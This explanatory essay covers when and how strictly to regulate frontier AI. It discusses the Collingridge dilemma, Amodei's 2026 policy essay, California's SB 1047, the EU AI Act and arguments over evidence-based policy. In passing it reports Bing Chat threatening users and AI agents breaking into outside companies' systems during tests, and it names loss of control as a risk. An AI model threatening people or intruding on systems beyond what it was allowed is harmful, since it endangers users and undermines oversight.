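# When to regulate AI: waiting for evidence, adaptive rules, and treating the most powerful systems like nuclear materials

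## What is the dispute about when and how strictly to regulate AI?

Governments that want to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to act and how strict to be. On timing, they can adopt binding rules before anyone has observed harm, wait until the harm is plain, or set up institutions that revise the rules as they learn. On strictness, they can have a regulator test and approve each of the most powerful AI systems, roughly as aviation authorities approve aircraft, or they can control who may possess such systems at all, as they do with materials that could be used in nuclear weapons. Scholars argued about the timing of technology regulation for decades before AI became a political issue. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed both timing and strictness in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for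 aviation-style rules at once and left open the possibility of nuclear-style control later.

### Models, weights and thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can write software, translate contracts and answer questions about virology, so a regulator cannot tell from the product alone how it will be used or how dangerous it will be. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, so a rule that names particular models soon becomes outdated.

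Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers set them by running huge amounts of data through the system and adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are what a thief would steal and a state would guard. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Nobody can recall these models once copies are out.

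Laws that regulate AI models have to define which models they cover. One way is a compute threshold, a cut-off based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anthropic's proposal for a US law would start at 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, and would apply only to developers with large AI revenues or research budgets, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. An auditor can check the amount of computing, but it is only a rough measure of danger because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. Anthropic wants to move in time to a capability threshold, a cut-off based on what a model can do in tests. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), already uses a capability threshold.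 The director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of hacking ability, so outsiders cannot see where the cut-off is.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its effects to decide how. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

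Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but it could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the effects of cars on social life. Today those harms are well known, but changing course is very hard. Collingridge called the first problem the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the second the "control horn".

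A technology gets harder to control partly because other technologies come to depend on it, so that changing it means changing them too. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason, which is that firms and users who profit from a technology form constituencies that defend it. Both mechanisms apply readily to AI. For example, a bank that has rebuilt its software around a particular model will not welcome an order to withdraw it.

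Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer "corrigible" choices, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with the rest of his thinking. Croy, who did engage with it, pointed out that corrigibility costs money, and that the ignorance that prevents people from foreseeing harm also prevents them from working out how much corrigibility to buy. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring the air for exhaust fumes. Croy's answer is that ignorance comes in degrees, and that for many technologies some useful prediction is possible fairly early. That fits AI reasonably well. By Amodei's account, Anthropic could see in 2023 that models might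 one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the risk would take or how best to test for it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of experience with pollution, reactors, aircraft and risky research, and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. The article treats knowledge of a risk and control over it as separate conditions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Engineers never calculated every path to an air crash, but regulators could require many redundant precautions without much political resistance because aircraft designs were highly standardized, operators were competent, and everyone dreaded a crash. AI falls among what the article calls "weakly defined" technologies, which are harder to regulate because one name covers many different activities, and a rule written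 for the whole category tends to cover too much or too little.

The speed of AI development may be new. About half a century passed between 1908, the year in Collingridge's example, and the discovery that car exhaust was causing the smog over Los Angeles. Amodei writes that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI developers, while Congress can take several years to act. A legislature could therefore start debating a law when AI's harms are still hard to predict and not vote on it until the technology has become hard to control.

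### Three answers on timing

Suppose a government is considering a rule that, before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must have outsiders test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The test might compare how far untrained people get with the model and without it. Two legislators can agree that a biological attack would be a catastrophe and still disagree about when the rule should take effect.

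Under the evidence-bound approach, a legislature passes binding rules only after someone has shown that a risk exists and what form it takes. Until then, developers would publish whatever biological tests they chose to run. The legislature would make testing compulsory only after, for example, controlled trials had shown that a model gives novices real help. It would then know which steps the model helps with and could design the test around them. Amodei took roughly this position on AI in 2023 and 2024. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser attribute a stronger version to Silicon Valley libertarians, who think it is far too early for any rules. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reply that waiting is itself a decision, much like letting pollution run its course before starting to clean it up. Their argument is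 stronger for biological weapons, because the evidence that finally convinces everyone might be an attack.

Anticipatory regulation means binding rules adopted before the harm they target has been observed. The testing duty would start now for every model above a compute threshold, and a developer whose model failed could not release it, even if no model had ever helped a would-be attacker. But legislators would have to define failure while knowledge is poor, and they may define it badly. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the pressure vessels, which exploded. Similarly, a biological test from the early days of chatbots might have checked whether a model could recite textbook facts, but not whether it could coach a beginner through a failed experiment.

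Under adaptive governance, the legislature would require testing and create a body to run it. That body would decide what the tests contain and would have to revise them, perhaps every year. The law could also contain a trigger, a stated condition that brings stronger rules into force once it is met. For instance, if a model gave novices more than a set amount of help, the regulator would gain the power to block its release. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser favor an approach of this kind. They regard bad early rules or dangerous delay as a false choice, because it assumes that a society can regulate only once. They also concede that adaptive regulation is difficult, because agreement on rules is hard to reach and institutions tend to keep the rules they have. A commitment to revise the rules also doesn't determine what developers must do on the first day, so an adaptive law can start out strict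 or nearly empty.

### Aircraft or nuclear materials

An aviation-style regime is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. A regulator or an approved inspector would test each model against safety standards, and the regulator could block a model or withdraw it. A model that passed could be sold to almost anyone. This approach is based on the assumption that the product is worth having and that the danger comes from bad design or careless operation.

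Under a strategic-materials regime, the state decides who may make, hold, move or use a material, as it does with plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Good engineering alone does not entitle a private firm to sell the material on the open market. For AI, the controlled items would presumably be model weights and the large computing clusters that produce them. The biological test would still exist, but passing it would no longer be enough. A developer might need permission before starting training, and might then have to keep the weights in a guarded facility and serve only cleared users.

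Amodei compares the most powerful AI systems to nuclear materials rather than nuclear power, and the difference matters. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists civilian nuclear power, along with civil aviation, among the risks that societies have managed well, but it lists the diversion of nuclear materials to weapons among the most serious problems still unresolved.

The word "strategic" also causes confusion. Amodei calls frontier models "tools of global and national strategic consequence", which could describe assets that a state wants to own and deny to rivals, or hazards that it wants contained wherever they are, including at home. Plutonium is both, and AI may be too, but the two views call for conflicting policies. A government that sees AI as an asset wants its own companies to build faster and its allies to buy from them, while one that sees it as a hazard would slow its own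 companies down.

Amodei's essay makes both a safety argument and a geopolitical one. On safety, it describes possible AI systems that resemble weaponizable nuclear materials and threaten humanity. On geopolitics, it compares a country with powerful AI facing a country without it to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen, and it urges democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The Decoder interprets the geopolitical argument as Cold War logic. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as similarly framing AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". Export controls on chips serve either purpose, so it is hard to tell from a politician's support for them which purpose the politician has in mind.

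### Amodei's staged position

Amodei's essay is the clearest statement of a position on regulation that changes with the evidence. He writes that a law on catastrophic AI risks passed in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless compliance work and missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency rules, which require developers to disclose safety procedures, test results and incidents but give nobody the power to block a model. It supported SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that targeted catastrophic risks more directly.

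He now thinks transparency is not enough. He changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he believes, leaves no doubt about the risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only because of those dangers, and there would be protections against political favoritism. Anthropic published the details in a legislative framework alongside the essay.

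Nuclear-style control might follow, "perhaps relatively soon", if the most powerful systems came to threaten humanity as a whole. Amodei's example is severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He says policymakers should lay the foundations for a faster response but should not get ahead of themselves, and he names no test result or event that would show the time had come. Cyberattacks gave a warning that most of society could survive and learn from, but someone who doubts that biological attacks would do the same has little reason to accept a second period of waiting.

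Amodei also runs Anthropic, which these rules would cover. The Decoder notes that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June and released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of the Mythos class, in the week of the essay. The rules could both hurt and help Anthropic commercially. It would have to pay for the tests and could have its own releases blocked, and its proposed thresholds exempt small firms. But complying would cost less for a company that already runs such tests than for a rival that doesn't, and limits on models could fall hardest on developers who publish their weights. Gao (高, 2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves, arguing that open models widen competition and strengthen cyberdefense, and that without them a few closed developers would monopolize the market. OpenAI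 wants a single federal standard in place of state laws. Google wants an independent body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary safety audits.

### US law in December 2026

By late 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, yet no federal statute required anyone to test a frontier model before release. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days and states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, but in the month it was issued the administration used export powers to make Anthropic suspend access to its strongest models. States such as California and New York impose the binding duties. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, its Republican sponsor. *Senate AI bill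 would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would add a power to block releases and override state AI laws. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the White House and six companies set deadlines under a nonbinding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though they think a federal standard could result.

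## Why might rules written before the evidence fail?

Amodei's reasons for waiting in 2023 and 2024 came from an older case against early regulation. That case consists of several claims, and a legislator can accept some and reject others.

### The knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among its participants, and that no central planner can collect it. Amodei applies this point to regulators, who he argues often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs and so write rules that are burdensome and don't work. The information gap is wide in AI because the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer.

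*Rules for Robots*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, proposes a procedure to avoid such failures. A regulator should first show that a problem exists, then define the outcome it wants, list the alternatives and rank them. The problem must be substantial and usually systemic, so a few bad examples are not enough. The paper describes rules that skip these steps as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase it borrows from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. The procedure suits facial recognition software that misidentifies people of one race, since an analyst can count the errors. It is much less suited to biological attacks, and the paper acknowledges that existential risks may need more aggressive treatment.

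Hayek was writing about knowledge that somebody already has, but in 2024 much of the knowledge about AI safety did not exist yet. Anthropic had written the industry's first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to test each generation of models for catastrophic abilities and to add safeguards when a model crosses set thresholds. In a letter to a California legislator, Anthropic (2024) admitted that its leaders had worked on the policy for months and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A state agency would probably have done worse. But leaving the matter to developers doesn't solve the problem if they don't know what works either. And where developers do know something that regulators don't, a law can make them disclose it. The knowledge problem is therefore a good reason not to dictate methods, but a weaker reason to have no law.

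### Rules aimed at the wrong risks

Amodei's most specific evidence that early rules focus on the wrong things comes from Anthropic's own policy. He writes that if the company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, requirements that matter very little will very likely take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times. Anthropic could rewrite its policy each time, but a company bound by a statute would have to keep meeting the unimportant requirements until a legislature changed the law.

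The 95% figure is hard to assess because Amodei gives no breakdown of hours or costs and doesn't name the useless requirements or the missing risks. In July 2024 Anthropic had called the same policy an effective way to manage risk and a reasonable burden for a company of its size. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Anthropic was free to drop what didn't work. It also discovered which requirements were useless by trying to follow them, and would have learned less if it had waited for the evidence before writing a policy. The example is therefore strong evidence against fixing early rules in place, but only weak evidence against writing them.

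### Statutes that outlive their reasons

The law scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Their main reason is that statutes are "sticky". Once a law is in force, companies plan around it, and the people who earn a living from compliance want to keep it. Laws can therefore become entrenched, much as technologies do in the Collingridge dilemma.

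Dickinson and Frazier give the example of a California rule on the flammability of furniture fabric. Manufacturers did not want to make separate sofas for one large state, so the rule effectively became a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants spread through American homes before anyone understood the health risks. Another example is the environmental impact statement that federal law requires for many projects. A statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and the Government Accountability Office found little information on whether the statements are worth it. They expect AI audits to have the same problem if a legislature orders them without paying for experts who can judge the results.

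They also argue that early law cuts short the period in which society learns from use. Nobody finds out how people would have used a product that a rule kept off the market. Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, in which judges extend principles such as negligence and product liability to new facts one case at a time. If a chatbot invents a damaging story about someone, for instance, a court can apply the existing law of defamation, and the lawsuit will bring out facts that no legislator could have anticipated. Where legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier want three devices in it:

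- a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless legislators renew it
- a sunrise clause, which delays the law until, for example, an agency has the expertise to enforce it
- a compulsory review of whether the law reduced the harm it was aimed at

They doubt that legislators will adopt any of these, because voters reward visible action more than patience.

The common law works well for defamation because the harms are fairly small and frequent, and the victim can sue. It works badly for a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, because a lawsuit would start after the event that the law was supposed to prevent, and the damages would probably exceed anything a developer could pay. Dickinson and Frazier do accept targeted, temporary statutes for "truly novel, systemic risks", which is close to what supporters of adaptive governance want. The remaining disagreement is partly about the value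 of waiting, which depends on weighing the risk of a law that is hard to repeal against the risk of a disaster that nobody can undo.

### Who can afford to comply

Compliance has fixed costs that a company with a thousand lawyers can easily absorb but that may force a company with ten employees to give up a product. In *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Midha called California's SB 1047 a "regressive tax" on AI innovation. He predicted that large companies would use their lobbyists to shape the definitions, and that the legal risk would crush open-source AI research. The firm invests in startups, so it had an interest in the outcome. Still, fixed compliance costs are a familiar burden on small companies in other industries, and how much they matter depends on whom a law covers.

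### California's SB 1047

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill's main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that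 a model commits with little human oversight. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

Midha's complaint is wrong about direct costs, because a startup that spent $5 million adapting someone else's model would have had none of a developer's duties. The complaint is stronger for open-weight models, because the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that copies with lighter fine-tuning did not pose unreasonable risks. A company that published its weights would have been responsible for changes it could not see, and it might have stopped publishing. Startups and academics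 would then have lost the free models they built on. That would have done real harm to open-source research, but would have been far from ending it.

Anthropic declined to support the bill as it then stood in a letter of July 23, 2024, signed by Hank Dempsey, its state policy lead. Dempsey warned that the state might "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes, and compared safety protocols to "wet clay" that the law could harden too early. Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would publish a protocol of its own design, and the state would punish only dishonesty, failure to have or follow a protocol, and imminent catastrophic risks. If a catastrophe did happen, a poor protocol would count against the developer in court. This plan lets developers experiment, but like the common law, it has the weakness of relying on liability after the harm is done.

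Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, including the removal of a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have written guidance for developers. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom in a letter signed by Amodei that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei liked the duty to be honest about safety protocols and the incentive to make them effective. He worried that auditors would have to judge vague standards such as "reasonable care", and that the attorney general could still ask a court for an order before any harm had occurred. He expected serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. He thought prescriptive rules like those for aerospace might make sense in two or three years, and he called for aviation-style rules 22 months later.

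Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. But he did not follow the evidence-bound approach strictly, since he wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that safety protocols must be adopted.

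Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied the same day in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it and the developers themselves acknowledged that the risks were real and growing. Those developers had already made voluntary commitments on safety, but nobody could enforce them. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, presented the bill as modest, since it mostly told developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it.

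Wiener's charge of inconsistency is not quite fair. A bad proxy can both catch harmless uses of big models and miss dangerous small ones. The later evidence on compute supports Newsom in part. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a capable model with a reported cost of only about $6 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS. The total spending behind it seems to have been much higher. A California agency would have revised SB 1047's compute threshold every year from 2027. But it could not have changed the $100 million cost condition, which the statute fixed except for inflation adjustments, so the law would not have covered a cheap but dangerous model.

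Dickinson and Frazier predicted that many more models would cross the compute threshold than legislators intended. But CSIS reports that by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that changed Amodei's mind, was not among them, though Epoch may have had no estimate for it. So far, the danger seems to be that such a threshold covers too few models.

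However, SB 1047 chose its risks better than the mis-targeting argument suggests. Amodei now wants compulsory tests for four dangers, and the bill named two of them, cyberattacks and biological weapons. It came close to the third, loss of control, by covering serious crimes that a model commits with little oversight. It also touched on the fourth, automated AI research, by requiring each protocol to explain how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to create another dangerous model. The bill mostly left the harder question of how to test for these dangers to the developers.

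SB 1047 was vetoed, so nobody ever had to comply with it, and it is not an example of an early rule that failed in practice. That doesn't show it would have worked. Auditors might have spent their time on paperwork, as Amodei feared. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, and the newer state bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan dropped its shutdown requirement. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the transparency law that Wiener wrote next, it contrasted the new bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, which was harsher than Amodei's assessment in his August 2024 letter.

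### The EU AI Act

The European Union passed an early law, and its legislators have had to change course twice. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could use it for almost anything, so it did not clearly fit the proposal's categories.

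The Act was still under negotiation, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models before they adopted it in 2024. All developers of such models must supply technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can amend that threshold without a new act of Parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold, which answers Newsom's objection about small models better than SB 1047 did. Legislators left most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice because, as CSIS explains, the technology was so new.

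This history gives some support to both sides. The Commission's experts spent years on a proposal and failed to provide for the kind of AI that would soon dominate the debate, much as the knowledge problem predicts. Legislators filled the gap before the law took effect, but they were lucky with the timing. If Parliament had finished its work in early 2022, it would have had to reopen a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

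The EU did reopen the law in 2026, over the high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* press release of June 29. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance required, which Dickinson and Frazier's sunrise clause is meant to prevent.

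Some of the other changes seem to correct rules that were badly targeted. Legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked classing harmless systems as high-risk. They relaxed a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, partly because it burdened smaller companies most. That supports the argument about compliance costs, at least for rules that cover every business rather than a few giant developers. Legislators also tightened the law by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which the 2024 list of prohibited practices did not cover.

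Statutes can evidently be easier to change than Dickinson and Frazier fear. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the amendments on November 19, 2025, and legislators separated them from a larger package so that they would take effect before the August deadline. They entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline.

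Still, the amendment was not driven by evidence alone. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, in The Regulatory Review, note that commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had reportedly pressed the EU to loosen its rules on large American AI companies. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right thought the changes did not go far enough. The official reasons are credible, because the standards were late. But if legislators can amend a law quickly when they learn something, they can also do so under pressure, and people whom an AI system screens for jobs will now wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

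The Omnibus was also an easy test of whether rules can be repaired. Legislators mostly postponed duties that no company yet had to meet, so few businesses had a stake in keeping them. Dickinson and Frazier warn about rules that have been in force long enough for companies, auditors and consultants to depend on them. The AI Act's high-risk rules cannot reach that stage until well after December 2027.

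## What does waiting for evidence cost?

A legislature that waits for evidence assumes the evidence will appear. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that much of it won't, because the companies that could produce it have little reason to. They agree that policy should rest on evidence, but object to a standard of proof so high that governments neglect whatever is hard to study. They were responding to several recent statements, including Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and an essay by Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz. Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood the "marginal risk" of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

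### How the evidence gets skewed

Developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot for searching the web, and users found that it sometimes turned hostile and even threatened them. Nobody was harmed, and Microsoft patched the problems, but it never published a report on what had caused them, so outside researchers could not learn from its mistakes.

Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A researcher can count how often a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and a developer can train it to stop. Subtler prejudice, such as the ideas a model associates with different groups, survives that training and is harder to detect. A legislator who acts only on solid findings will tend to regulate the insults. The risk of an event that has never happened is even harder to measure. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions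 before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues think that record helped people discount the safety warnings.

Who pays for research also matters. In one sample, most computer science professors had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money from one. Five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. A legislator would have wanted to know about those ties, even though they don't make the article wrong.

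Officials can ask companies for evidence, though they may not get much. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This counts against the common fear that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical material. But the study counted citations, so we can learn little from it about the test results that companies keep private.

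### Tobacco and fossil fuels

In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the climate skeptic Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues quote both statements beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They draw on the work of historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who described how industries delayed rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by promoting favorable research and insisting it was too soon to act. S. J. Green, who had helped run such a campaign as head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

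These cases show that an industry can use calls for evidence to stall. They are less useful for judging who is right about AI. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the tobacco industry was denying evidence that already existed. In 2024 there was little direct evidence that AI models could cause mass casualties, and an honest skeptic would have used much the same words as a dishonest one. AI developers have also been unusually public about the dangers of their products. The two industries are more alike in that tobacco companies knew more about their products than outsiders did, as AI developers do now.

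### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains the best-known statement of the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

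This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but Collingridge assumed that people learn more about a technology as time passes. AI developers have often replaced a model by the time researchers finish studying it, so some of what a government learns by waiting is about a product that few people still use. Testing models before release helps, but the report's experts found that the results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use.

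### How often is precaution a false alarm?

Choosing between the two errors would be easier if anyone knew how often early rules turn out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 alleged cases of over-regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies or national agencies, or against individual scientific papers if there were no such reviews.

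To count as a false alarm, a case had to pass two tests. A government must have acted against a suspected risk, and later science must have shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose it. Only four of the 88 passed:

- a 1971 US decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin
- the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976
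- US reluctance to allow the irradiation of food

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The science was still unsettled for another third, including whether mobile phones cause brain tumors. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, or disputes in which critics had looked at only one of several risks.

Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced goes further than their method can support. The 88 cases are complaints rather than a sample of precautionary rules, and most came from four publications. The figure of four out of 88 therefore measures how often the complainers were right, by a demanding test, and not how often regulation is mistaken. The definition also leaves out rules that address a real but small danger at an absurd cost, which many critics of precaution have in mind. In a critique on Cambridge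 Network, the Scientific Alliance objected that the 67% line was a subjective judgment. It also complained that the study treated the supposed dangers of the MMR vaccine as an open question, although the chapter lists that scare among alarms that no regulator acted on and cites large studies that found no link to autism.

The swine flu case is the most useful for AI. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain that resembled the Spanish flu of 1918, and one of them died. Officials had good reasons to hurry, because new strains had always led to major epidemics, and in 1957 and 1968 vaccines had come too late for most people. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the program caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but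 storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The advisory committee never properly discussed the idea, though a few members who considered it during a break thought distribution would take too long. A government that trains AI inspectors before giving them the power to block anything would be taking a similar approach, and it would face the same doubt about whether it could act fast enough once the danger became clearer.

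### How fast models improve and laws pass

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the speed of AI progress for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it succeeds at 50% of the time. Time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR's earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year (*METR Time Horizons*). The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

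American law moves more slowly. Congress must usually pass a statute first. Then, as Tran and colleagues explain, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them before issuing a final version. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office traced 16 federal rules and found that agencies took about four years on average to issue them, with a range from one year to nearly 14. At METR's current rate, time horizons would double 13 times in four years, an increase of about ten-thousandfold. This calculation is not a forecast, but even if the trend were far slower, the technology would be very different by the time the rule was final.

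States are quicker. California legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, about three doublings later. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027, about six doublings later.

The comparison has limits, because a tenfold longer time horizon does not mean ten times the help for someone building a weapon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

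Fast progress makes waiting riskier, but it also means that laws written today will go out of date sooner. A rule that names particular tests will age quickly, while a duty to publish test results applies equally well to next year's models.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues build their proposal on a similar distinction. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. "Process" rules govern how developers go about it, like nutrition labeling rules for food. They argue that poor knowledge can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules help governments learn more. They defend compute thresholds on the same basis. A badly chosen threshold does real damage if it triggers a ban, but if it triggers registration, some companies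 just register unnecessarily.

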